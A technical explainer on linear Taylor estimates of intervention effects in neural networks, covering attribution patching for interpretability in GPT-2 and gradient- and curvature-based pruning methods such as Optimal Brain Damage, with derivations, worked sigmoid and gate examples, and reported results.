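# Estimating the Effect of Small Interventions on Neural Networks with First-Order Taylor Approximations

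## The linear estimate, its error and its cost

A first-order Taylor approximation estimates the change in a function's output by multiplying the slope at the starting point by the change in input. A neural network is a function with millions or billions of quantities that someone could change. These are its weights, which are set once in training, and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes the slope with respect to all of them in a single run, so researchers can estimate the effects of many interventions, such as deleting a weight or replacing one activation with another, without carrying any of them out.

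People mostly estimate the effects of small interventions to find out which parts of a network matter for a particular task or behaviour. An engineer who wants a smaller network needs to know which parts to remove. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs, search thousands or millions of candidates for the few dozen parts behind one behaviour. The direct method is to change one part, run the network, record the result, and repeat for each part. The Taylor estimate replaces all those runs with one gradient computation. It takes very little compute, but it is badly wrong for some parts.

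### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the standard equations for computing the logits from the input tokens.

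At every token position the model holds a vector, the *residual stream*. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI on which much interpretability work has been tried out first, the vector has 768 entries. Each layer adds to it twice, once from an attention block and once from a multilayer perceptron (MLP):

x_mid = x + Attention(x), then x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

No block overwrites the stream. The vector at the end is the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added along the way.

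An *attention head* moves information from one position to another. It multiplies the stream at the current position by a learned matrix to form a *query*, and the stream at each position up to the current one by a different matrix to form a *key*. The dot product of the query with a key, suitably scaled, is that position's score. The *softmax* function turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that sum to one:

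weightⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The head then averages the positions' contents (their *values*), weighted by those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its *neurons* takes the dot product of the stream with its own input weights and passes the result through a curved function such as GELU, which is almost flat for very negative inputs and almost a straight line for large positive ones. The neuron then multiplies its output weights by the function's output and adds them to the stream.

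The additions cause no error in a linear estimate, since a linear function equals its own first-order approximation. The error comes from the softmax, the neurons' nonlinear activation functions, the products of queries with keys and of attention weights with values, and layer normalisation, a rescaling step that the equations above leave out.

### Activation patching

A much-used test case, indirect object identification, comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". One can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Across 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the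 average gap between the two logits was 3.56.

This gap, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", is the usual measure of the behaviour. It equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, because the normalising constant cancels. Anything that raises both logits equally also cancels, so the parts of the model that only detect that some name should come next don't affect the score, as Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching*.

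To find the parts that do influence it, researchers use *activation patching*, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes. The sentence above serves as the clean prompt. A corrupted prompt differs from it in one respect, for instance "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". Researchers run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the clean prompt, but replace one component's activation with the saved one and let all later layers recompute. The resulting change in the logit gap is that component's effect. They repeat this for each component, which may be a whole layer, a head, a single neuron, or any of these at one token position.

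Patching in this direction, from corrupted into clean, is called *noising* and tests whether the clean activation was necessary for the behaviour. The opposite, *denoising*, patches a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In Nanda's example of denoising, he restored the residual stream in GPT-2 small one layer and one position at a time. The deciding information was at the position of the repeated name in the early layers and at the final position in the late layers, with the shift occurring around layers 7 and 8.

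The result depends on the pair of prompts. The two sentences about Mary and John are identical up to the second subject, and GPT-2 computes the activations at each position only from that position and earlier ones, so every activation before that word is the same in both runs. Patching those activations changes nothing, however much they contribute to the answer. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which also removes the information that any name occurs twice. Heimersheim and Nanda advise narrow changes to the prompt for exploring and broad ones for confirming a finished hypothesis.

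An older alternative to patching is to set a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the component's average output as a constant offset. They instead replaced the output with its average over the three-name sentences.

### Deriving the estimate

Call the number of interest the *utility* U. In the example it is the logit gap, and it can equally be a loss or a test score. Let a be a component's activation in the unchanged run and δ the *perturbation*, the change that the intervention makes to it. For patching, δ is the activation on the other prompt minus a. For setting the activation to zero, δ = −a. The same notation covers the deletion of a weight w, where δ = −w. With everything else in the input held fixed, the *exact effect* is

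Δ = U(a + δ) − U(a)

and measuring it takes a run of the changed network.

Now draw a straight line from a to a + δ and let t run from 0 to 1 along it. By the chain rule, the slope of U at the point t is ∇U(a + tδ)·δ, where ∇U is the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of U with respect to the entries of a. Adding up the slope along the line gives the exact effect:

Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇U(a + tδ)·δ dt

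So Δ is the average slope over the whole path. The *linear estimate* replaces that average with the slope at the very start:

Δ̂ = ∇U(a)·δ

When U is the patching score, this estimate is called *attribution patching*. The code subtracts the two saved activations, multiplies the difference elementwise by the gradient, and sums the entries.

The error follows from taking the expansion one step further. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of U at a. Then

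Δ = ∇U(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

The middle term measures *curvature*, how fast the gradient itself changes along the perturbation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, bound the last term under a smoothness condition. U must be twice continuously differentiable around the line, and between the start and the point t the Hessian may change by at most L·t‖δ‖ for some constant L. The exact remainder of the linear estimate is ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀH(a + tδ)δ dt. Take out ½ δᵀHδ, and what remains is at most ∫₀¹ (1 − t)·L·t‖δ‖³ dt, so

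|Φ(δ)| ≤ L‖δ‖³ / 6

Halving the perturbation δ halves the linear term, reduces the curvature term to a quarter of its size, and reduces the bound on the remaining terms to an eighth. The linear estimate is therefore as accurate as needed when δ is small enough.

The standard parts of a transformer mostly meet the condition. Zhang and Wang list GELU, SiLU, softmax, and normalisation of vectors whose entries are not all equal. A function with a corner, such as ReLU, fails the condition wherever the line crosses the corner. Even when L is finite, it can be large, and in activation patching δ cannot be chosen to be small because the two prompts determine it. Zhang and Wang estimated L by probing the Hessian at three points on each path. The resulting bound held for 82% of the combinations of component and prompt in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It presumably failed in the others because probing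 three points did not reveal the largest change on the path.

The estimated effect of an intervention depends on both the gradient and the actual change in activation. The size of the gradient alone, which people sometimes use to measure importance, is the *sensitivity*, or the response to a hypothetical unit change. Suppose one head has a gradient of length 5 but its activation moves by only 0.01 between the prompts. Its estimated effect is at most 0.05. Another head has a gradient of length 0.1, but its activation moves by 3, so its estimated effect can be as high as 0.3. Direction also matters, since a perturbation at right angles to the gradient has an estimated effect of zero at any length. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes the same distinction for input words, explaining that a model can be sensitive at some position in the text even if the word there mattered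 little for the prediction.

### A sigmoid worked through

The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, and its slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Let U = σ(z), where z is the activation to change.

| Start z | Perturbation δ | Slope at start | Linear estimate | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.0498 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.482 |
| 6 | −6 | 0.00247 | −0.0148 | −0.4975 |
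| 0 | 6 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.4975 |

For the small step, the estimate is accurate to within half a percent. For δ = 4, it is about twice the actual change, and a change that large is impossible because σ starts at 0.5 and can never rise by more than 0.5.

The estimate in the third row is worse, too small by a factor of about 34. At z = 6 the curve is nearly flat, a state called *saturation*, so the slope there barely reflects the long drop that begins a few units to the left. A researcher going down a list of estimates would pass over this component, a *false negative*, although its exact effect is larger than that of the component in the row above.

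Adding more Taylor terms does not fix the estimate in either case. At z = 0 the second derivative is zero by symmetry, and the cubic term is −δ³/48. For δ = 4 that is −1.33, which changes the estimate from 1.0 to −0.33, giving it the wrong sign. At z = 6 the curvature term adds −0.044 and brings the estimate to −0.059, but the true change is still more than eight times larger. Zhang and Wang use the size of the curvature term relative to the linear one as a reliability score. This ratio is about 3 at z = 6, which indicates that the linear estimate is unreliable, but it is zero for the step from 0 to 4 and so does not indicate the error there.

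Attention in transformers behaves the same way. If only one key changes, the attention weight on its position is exactly a sigmoid of that position's score, shifted by a constant that depends on the other scores. A head that puts 99.75% of its attention on one token is at z = 6, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe this saturation in *AtP* and trace many false negatives to it. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and linearising only what comes after it.

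This flaw was known before anyone patched transformers. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) requires an attribution method to give a feature a non-zero share if changing that feature alone changes the prediction. Gradients violate this requirement. The paper's example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and is flat after x = 1. The gradient there is zero, even though x accounts for the whole rise, and multiplying it by δ still gives zero.

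### The clean end and the corrupted end

The last two rows of the table cover the same stretch of curve in opposite directions, so their exact effects differ only in sign. Each estimate uses the slope at its own starting point, so the estimate of −0.0148 is far too small in magnitude and the estimate of 1.5 is three times too large.

Attribution patching involves the same choice. Kramár and colleagues take the gradient on the clean prompt, which approximates noising, while Nanda takes it on the corrupted prompt, which approximates denoising. In a real network, the rest of the model is also in a different state on the two prompts, so the exact effects of noising and denoising can differ even in size.

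Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with two components, A and B, that feed an AND gate or an OR gate. Each component equals 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Their gates output only 0 or 1, but the estimate requires derivatives, so we can write AND as the product AB and OR as A + B − AB.

| Gate and patch | Exact effect of A alone | Linear estimate for A | Sum of the estimates for A and B | Exact effect of both together |
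|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, noising | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| AND, denoising | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| OR, noising | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| OR, denoising | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

The estimate is exact for each single patch, because both formulas are linear in A when B is fixed. But A appears essential on one prompt and irrelevant on the other. Noising detects both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. A gradient from the corrupted prompt estimates the effects of denoising, so comparing it with exact noising effects will produce some disagreement that does not come from curvature.

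Heimersheim and Nanda say that real transformers contain both arrangements. A late head that depends on an early one behaves like an AND gate, and a spare head that can replace another behaves like an OR gate. Because both occur, neither end of the line is right in general.

### What the estimate costs

For each pair of prompts, activation patching needs one forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) per component, plus a small fixed number of passes to save the activations. Attribution patching needs two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass to cover every component. Backpropagation computes the gradient at each activation as it works from the output towards the input, so a single backward pass gives the gradients for all heads and neurons.

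Nanda works out the saving for GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2 small and has 1,200 heads. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, or about 30,000 times fewer. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair to activation patching. It would be more sensible to first patch each head at all positions together, which takes 1,200 passes, and then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter.

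Intervening on every neuron one at a time is impractical in a large model. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, where each neuron counts once per position. At one forward pass per node and a hundred passes a second, testing them all on that prompt would take about ten months. Using more prompts multiplies the compute for these tests and for the linear estimate by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

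### Ranking matters more than magnitude

Few researchers treat the linear estimate as final. Kramár and colleagues use it for *screening*, computing it for all components and sorting them by its absolute value. They then go down the list and measure each component's exact effect by patching, which they call *verification*. In Nanda's example, screening all 120,000 combinations of head and position and verifying the top thousand takes about as much compute as 1,004 forward passes, less than 1% of what patching every combination would take.

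In this procedure, the estimates only need to rank the components well. Doubling every estimate would not change the ranking, and verification replaces the highest estimates with exact values anyway. Kramár and colleagues therefore score a method by the total number of forward passes, including screening, that it needs to verify the K components with the largest exact effects. They acknowledge that they offer no evidence on how close the estimated magnitudes are to the true ones.

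A false positive then does much less harm than a false negative. A false positive, a component with a high estimate but hardly any effect, wastes one forward pass, after which the researcher drops it from the list. A false negative has a low estimate, just like the components that really are unimportant. The only sure way to find it is to keep verifying components, and the screen was meant to avoid verifying them all. Nanda weighs the errors the same way, since he sees attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses for stricter tests, and a component that is left off the list never gets tested.

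In line with this reasoning, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over many prompt pairs. Otherwise, a head that adds 0.5 to the utility on one pair and subtracts 0.5 on the next would average out to zero and be missed. Taking absolute values ranks some heads with no consistent effect too high, but these are false positives, which are the less serious kind of error.

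All this assumes that someone verifies the estimates. When the estimates are the final result, as in a chart of average effects across a model, their size matters again, and checking only the top of the list may not be enough. For this reason, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) judge estimates by their mean absolute error in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They also point out that a large effect does not imply a large error. The saturated sigmoid, for example, has an estimate close to zero and an error of almost half a unit.

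### Adding estimates up

Linear estimates are appealing partly because they add. Nanda notes that the estimate for an attention block is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head across the whole prompt is the sum over positions. Adding estimates works within a layer but not across layers. For example, the gradient at a head in layer 7 already includes any influence that passes through a head in layer 8. If both heads are patched, the patch in layer 8 overwrites that influence, but the sum of the two estimates still includes it.

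Even within a layer, the exact effects of changing components separately need not sum to the effect of changing them together. If an intervention changes two components by δ₁ and δ₂, the second-order expansion contains a curvature term for each component and a cross term, δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂, where H₁₂ holds the mixed second derivatives. Neither the linear estimates nor the exact effects measured one at a time include the cross term, so verifying components individually does not reveal it. This term can be large. Under noising, the two linear estimates for the AND gate sum to −2, while the joint effect is −1. For the OR gate, they sum to zero, while the joint effect is again −1. Computing the cross terms for all pairs is impractical at scale because, according to Zhang and Wang, the work grows with the square of the number of components.

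This hardly matters for ranking single components, but it matters a good deal for a *circuit*, a set of components that is supposed to produce a behaviour together. A circuit is *faithful* if it performs like the whole model when everything outside it is knocked out. Zhang, Zheng and Wang warn that accurate estimates of isolated effects do not establish that a circuit is faithful.

The standard example of backup heads comes from GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. Wang and colleagues identified three heads, the Name Movers, that copy the right name to the output. When they knocked out all three at once, the logit gap fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little had taken over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such backups to OR gates, but say the compensation is usually partial. In one study, the backups made up about 70% of the lost contribution. An exact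 patch on the original head alone would then still measure the remaining 30%, which in most cases is enough to keep the head on the list.

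## Removing weights and channels from trained networks

Engineers used Taylor estimates for *pruning* for decades before anyone patched a transformer. Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster, or to stop it from memorising its training examples. The utility is the training loss, so a positive effect means the deletion does harm. Deleting a weight w corresponds to the perturbation δ = −w, which need not be small.

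Pruning removes the components with the lowest estimated effects, whereas interpretability researchers verify those with the highest. Engineers usually prune without first measuring the exact effects, so a false negative means deleting an important component. Further training can often repair the damage.

### A gate on each unit

In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without it minus the error with it. Measuring this exactly takes a full pass through the training set for every unit. To avoid that, they imagined a gate α that multiplies the unit's output on its way to the next layer. The unit works normally at α = 1 and has no influence at α = 0. They then estimated the effect of closing the gate from the slope at α = 1:

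E(α = 0) − E(α = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂α

The gates do not have to be added to the network, because backpropagation gives the derivative without them. By the chain rule, ∂E/∂α equals the unit's activation a times ∂E/∂a. Up to sign, this product is the linear estimate of how much the error E changes when the activation is set to zero.

They first tried the estimate on a small network with four inputs. Input A alone determined the right answer, B and C correlated with it (at 0.6 and 0.2), and D was irrelevant. Averaged over 100 training runs, removing A raised the error by 5.36. The estimated increase was 0.46, almost twelve times too small, but the estimates for the other inputs were all within 0.03 of zero, so A was still clearly the most important. The connection weights were a poorer guide to which inputs mattered. They were 3.15 for A, 1.23 for B and 0.83 for C, roughly in line with the correlations,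 although the network barely needed B or C.

The choice of error function mattered a great deal. Mozer and Smolensky trained their networks on squared error but computed relevance from absolute error, because the slope of squared error shrinks to zero as the output approaches its target. Suppose the target is 1, the output is 0.95, and removing a unit would lower the output to −1. The squared error would rise by almost 4, but the first-order estimate, based on the slope at 0.95, is only 0.195. The absolute error would rise by 1.95, which equals its first-order estimate.

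In the second test, the choice of error function changed the ranking. One hidden unit handled a rule that covered 15 of 16 cases, and another handled the single exception. With absolute error, the estimated relevances were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error they were 0.029 and 0.033, so pruning the unit with the lower estimate would have wrongly removed the rule unit. The network learned the exception last, and that case had the largest remaining error and produced most of the gradient.

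Mozer and Smolensky pruned networks by repeatedly removing the least relevant unit and retraining. On a problem with seven inputs that can be solved using only two well-chosen ones, this left a sufficient pair in all 100 runs. Removing inputs at random would do so 9.5% of the time.

### Optimal Brain Damage

A year later, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, worked with individual weights and with the second-order term. If each weight wᵢ changes by δᵢ, the loss changes by

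ΔE = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + higher-order terms

where gᵢ is the gradient for weight i and the h's are entries of the Hessian. Three assumptions reduce this to something computable:

1. Training has reached a local minimum. Every gᵢ is then zero, and the first sum disappears.
2. The effect of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate effects. This removes the cross terms. The network in the paper had about 2,600 parameters, so its full Hessian had some 6.5 million entries.
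3. The loss is nearly quadratic, so the higher-order terms are negligible.

Only the diagonal terms remain. Setting δ = −w gives the *saliency* of a weight:

s = ½ h w²

The diagonal entries h come from a backward pass that is much like ordinary backpropagation and takes a similar amount of computation. They help identify small weights with high saliency, which would be lost by simply deleting the smallest weights. For example, a weight of 2 with curvature 0.01 has a saliency of 0.02, but a weight of 0.2 with curvature 10 has a saliency of 0.2.

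Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on a network that read handwritten digits, with 2,578 free parameters and about 9,300 training examples. They deleted weights in order of saliency and compared the measured loss with the loss predicted by summing the saliencies. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, the measured loss rose above the prediction. They attribute this to the neglected cross terms, which become more important as deletions accumulate, and to the higher-order terms, which grow once larger weights are deleted. With retraining, the network's performance stayed almost the same until about 1,500 parameters had been deleted.

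They also used saliencies to prune an earlier network with 10,000 parameters by hand, and found they could remove an entire layer. Squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, yet the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits. Even a perfect prediction of the loss would have been misleading here, because the loss was a poor measure of how well the network classified digits.

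Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the diagonal assumption and used all the second derivatives. They reported that magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage often removed the wrong weights.

### Signed and absolute averages

Le Cun and colleagues discarded the first-order term because its average over the training examples is zero at a minimum. Individual examples still have nonzero gradients there, which cancel in the average. Suppose the product of gradient and weight is +1 for one example and −1 for another. The signed average is 0, but the average absolute value and the average square are both 1. For another weight, the products might be +0.01 and −0.01. The signed average is again 0, but the average absolute value is 0.01. Only the average absolute value or the average square distinguishes the two weights.

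The same cancellation affects whole units, because setting a unit's output to zero is equivalent to deleting all its outgoing weights. If every weight's average gradient is zero, the signed estimate for the unit is also zero. This is another reason Mozer and Smolensky's separate error function helped, since a network at a minimum of the squared error is generally not at a minimum of the absolute error.

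Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues revived first-order pruning in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016). They argued that if the products of gradient and activation follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. This average is the pruning score, so the score measures how widely the products vary from example to example.

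It is less obvious that the absolute average should predict damage. To first order, the signed average is the correct estimate of the change in average loss, and it is correctly zero for both weights above. The absolute average instead estimates how far the loss on a typical example moves in either direction, so it could in principle be useless for predicting the change in average loss.

What connects them is curvature. Suppose the loss on one example is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Differentiating twice gives

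∂²L/∂w² = (∂L/∂w)² − (1/p) ∂²p/∂w²

If labels occur as often as the model predicts, the last term averages to zero, because the probabilities of all labels sum to one. The average curvature h then equals the average squared gradient, so the average of (gw)² is hw², twice the saliency from Optimal Brain Damage. A squared first-order score can therefore recover the second-order term without computing second derivatives. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) makes the connection through the Fisher information matrix, whose diagonal contains these average squared gradients. Trained networks meet the conditions only roughly, so experiments are needed to determine whether the scores work.

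### Comparing the scores with exact removal

Both papers prune convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. Each layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a *channel* or feature map. Deleting a whole channel speeds up the network on ordinary hardware, but zeroing scattered weights may not help without special hardware.

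The 2016 score multiplies the gradient by the activation at every position in the channel and averages the products over the positions. It then takes the absolute value of this average for each image and averages the absolute values over the images. Products can therefore cancel within an image but not between images. They should cancel within an image because deleting the channel affects all its positions at once.

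Molchanov and colleagues took VGG-16, an image network that they had fine-tuned to recognise 200 species of birds, and measured how the loss changed when they deleted each of its 4,224 channels in turn. They ranked the channels once by signed change and once by absolute change, then deleted channels in each order without retraining. The absolute ranking preserved more accuracy, even though the signed ranking starts with the channels whose removal lowers the loss. They attribute this to large changes making the network unstable as they accumulate, even when each one looks beneficial by itself. Because they measured the changes directly instead of using a Taylor estimate, this is a separate argument for ignoring the sign.

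Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, measured how closely each low-compute score matched the absolute ranking. Averaged over the layers, the correlation was 0.73 for the first-order score, 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage and 0.27 for weight magnitude. The first-order correlation varied from 0.95 in the first layer to 0.54 in the eighth.

Across all layers, the correlation fell to 0.14. This is odd for an estimate of a change in loss, which should have the same units in every layer. Part of the reason may be that the score averages over positions, whereas the linear estimate sums over them. A channel in VGG-16's first layer has 224 × 224 positions and one in its last convolutional layer has 14 × 14, so the same total effect gets a score 256 times smaller in the first layer. Rescaling the scores within each layer raised the correlation to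 0.73.

In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues dropped the rescaling and squared the estimate instead. They also returned to gates and found that their position was critical. Their networks used *batch normalisation*, which shifts and rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. If the gate comes before this step and the normalisation uses statistics from the current batch, halving the channel has no effect on the output, because the normalisation doubles it again. The slope is therefore zero, even though closing the gate completely would wipe out the channel's signal. In one group of layers in ResNet-18, the correlation between the first-order estimate and the effect of exact removal was 0.955 with the gates after normalisation and 0.275 with the gates before it.

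The table gives the rank correlations across all layers. The 2019 rows use gates after normalisation, and each entry in the 2016 rows uses the raw or the rescaled score, whichever did better.

| Network and data | Year | First-order score | Optimal Brain Damage | Weight magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 2016 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 2016 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
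| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2019 | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.861 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 2019 | 0.965 | – | 0.587 |
| VGG11-BN, ImageNet | 2019 | 0.999 | – | 0.812 |
| DenseNet-201, ImageNet | 2019 | 0.932 | – | 0.300 |

AlexNet is the exception, where even weight size was a better guide than the first-order score. On ResNet-18, Molchanov and colleagues also tried a score with both first-order and second-order terms, which reached 0.957, up from 0.924. They considered this improvement too small to justify computing the Hessian, and they did not have the memory to compute it for the ImageNet networks.

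They averaged the gradients over a small batch of examples before squaring them. Gradients of opposite sign can cancel in that average, but if the gradients are independent and average to zero, a batch of B examples divides the expected square by B for every weight, so the ranking stays the same. Using separate gradients for each example gave no improvement on ResNet-18.

*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* reports Pearson correlations above 0.92 between the estimated and actual changes in loss from removing neurons in ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201. These correlations don't support its conclusion that the change can be predicted almost exactly for every neuron. The correlation for ResNet-101, 0.925, leaves about 14% of the variance unexplained, and it would be just as high if every estimate were ten times too small. Some of the agreement also comes from differences between layers,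 since the average correlation within a layer was 0.877. Pruning, though, depends on the order of the estimates, and the results were good. After removing 30% of ResNet-101's parameters and 40% of its computation, with fine-tuning along the way, the ImageNet error was 22.65%, compared with 22.63% before.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee good pruning either. On ResNet-18, Optimal Brain Damage's scores correlated well with the exact effect of removing channels, but the method pruned the network poorly without fine-tuning. Molchanov and colleagues squared the scores to compute the correlation but pruned with the signed values, as the original method prescribes. Some of the diagonal curvatures in a deep network are negative, so the method removed the channels with the most negative scores first, which destabilised the network.

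### Replacing a unit with a constant

Researchers have since applied second-order pruning to language models. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) counts SparseGPT among the methods that approximate or invert the curvature of large networks, and names Wanda and LLM-Pruner as strong practical baselines for removing weights, channels or blocks. Asiaee's experiments use image models, one of them a small transformer, so they provide only indirect evidence about language models, but they test the local approximation in more detail than pruning benchmarks normally do.

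The method replaces a unit's output with a constant c, which need not be zero. The next layer can absorb the constant into its bias, so the unit disappears from the network completely. On example s, where the unit's activation is aₛ, the perturbation is c − aₛ. With gₛ and hₛ as the slope and curvature of the loss on that example, the predicted change in average loss is the average over examples of

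gₛ(c − aₛ) + ½ hₛ(c − aₛ)²

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best constant, provided the total curvature is positive:

c* = (Σ hₛaₛ − Σ gₛ) / Σ hₛ

The unit's score is the predicted change at c*. If every example has zero gradient and the same curvature h, c* is the unit's average activation and the score is ½h times the variance of its activation. Ranking units by variance, which others had proposed earlier, is therefore a special case.

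If the average gradient is zero but the gradients on individual examples are not, c* is still the average activation, but the score has an additional term, minus the average of gₛaₛ. This term is nonzero if, for example, the gradient is positive on examples where the unit is active and negative where it is not. Deleting a weight adds no such term, because w has the same value on every example and the average gradient it multiplies is zero.

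Another weakness of variance is that it depends on the scale of a unit's activation. Multiplying a ReLU unit's activation by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 doesn't change what the network computes, but it increases the variance by a factor of 10,000. When Asiaee rescaled units at random and kept the half with the highest variance, that half overlapped with the half chosen before rescaling about as much as two random halves would. The product of gradient and activation stays the same under rescaling, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the activation grows.

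The full quadratic score did worse than random removal on DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer. When Asiaee removed between a quarter and three quarters of the MLP units in the last layer, accuracy before fine-tuning fell from 84.6% to 72–76% with this score, but stayed at 83% or more with random removal. In a smaller convolutional network, Asiaee traced a similar failure to interactions between units. The method had chosen the constant that replaced each unit as if the other units would stay unchanged, but then replaced many units at once. Choosing the constants jointly reduced the damage.

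A direct measurement confirmed that the interactions were large. Optimal Brain Damage sets the off-diagonal terms of the Hessian to zero, but in random blocks of 32 units from the convolutional network, these terms had on average 85% of the norm of the whole matrix, or roughly 72% of the squared norm.

After ten epochs of fine-tuning, every method on DeiT-Tiny was within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy, and random removal gave the best single result. Each result is from one run, so the order means little. But the results show that accuracy after fine-tuning can be a weak test of a pruning score, because enough training may recover the accuracy lost by removing almost any set of weights or channels.

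### Why scores go stale

A score applies to the network it was computed on, and every deletion changes that network. Take a loss with two weights, E = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², and suppose training ends at w₁ = w₂ = 1, where the loss is zero. Each weight has curvature 1 and a saliency of ½, and deleting either one raises the loss by exactly ½. Deleting both raises it to 2, twice the sum of the saliencies. After w₁ is deleted, the gradient for w₂ is no longer zero, and a new second-order estimate correctly gives 1.5 as the further increase in loss from deleting w₂. If the engineer retrains after deleting w₁, w₂ grows to 2 and its saliency rises to 2.

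Scores computed before a deletion can also be too high afterward. With E = ½(w₁ − w₂)² and both weights at 1, deleting either weight alone again raises E by ½, but deleting both leaves E unchanged because the two weights only cancel each other.

Exact measurements also become outdated as pruning proceeds. On ResNet-18 without fine-tuning, Molchanov and colleagues compared pruning with scores computed only at the start to pruning with scores recomputed after each round of deletions. The fixed scores did clearly worse, and so did a fixed list of exact effects, so better estimates of individual effects would not have solved the problem. Remeasuring does help. In the first layer of a small network, repeatedly deleting the least harmful filter and remeasuring the others did almost as well as trying every combination, as long as few filters were deleted.

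For this reason, practical methods alternate between scoring and deleting. The 2016 procedure removed one channel at a time and fine-tuned briefly between removals. The 2019 procedure usually removed about 2% of the original filters per round. When Molchanov and colleagues removed 10,000 channels from ResNet-101 in one step and then fine-tuned, the ImageNet error was 25.3%, compared with 24.6% for gradual pruning. Re-scoring also helped in Asiaee's convolutional network. With half the units removed, it raised the smaller network's agreement with the original from 58.4% to 61.4% on tests in which Asiaee swapped internal activations between inputs.

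Re-scoring adds little computation to first-order pruning, because fine-tuning already computes the gradients. Curvature scores take more computation to update. In the 2016 experiments, iterative pruning took three times as long with Optimal Brain Damage as with the first-order score, although Molchanov and colleagues thought a better implementation could reduce the difference to 50%.

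## Attention heads and connections in GPT-2

Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic in early 2022 and later published it as an unfinished project. Like first-order pruning, the method multiplies a gradient by a change in activation, but it takes the change from a second prompt instead of setting the activation to zero. Nanda tested it on GPT-2 small with the Mary and John sentences. He backpropagated the logit gap through the corrupted run and, for every activation, saved the gradient that training software normally discards.

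### Why a patch might act almost linearly

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of nonlinear functions, but these functions are close to linear over a short enough distance. Nanda argues that a well-chosen patch covers only a short distance, so a linear approximation may still be accurate.

The two prompts differ in one word, so the model computes mostly the same things for both, such as that the text is English and that a name should come next. The patch also replaces the output of only one of the 144 heads. This usually changes the residual stream only a little, so the later layers receive nearly the same input.

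A linear estimate can handle a product when only one of its factors changes. A Name Mover head attends to "Mary" when its query encodes that John is the repeated name and the key at "Mary" marks a name. The attention score multiplies the query by the key, so it isn't linear in both together. But the first clause is identical in the two prompts, so the keys there stay fixed and the score is linear in the query. If both had to change, as with the AND gate under denoising, the linear estimate would miss the effect, but so would an exact patch on either one alone.

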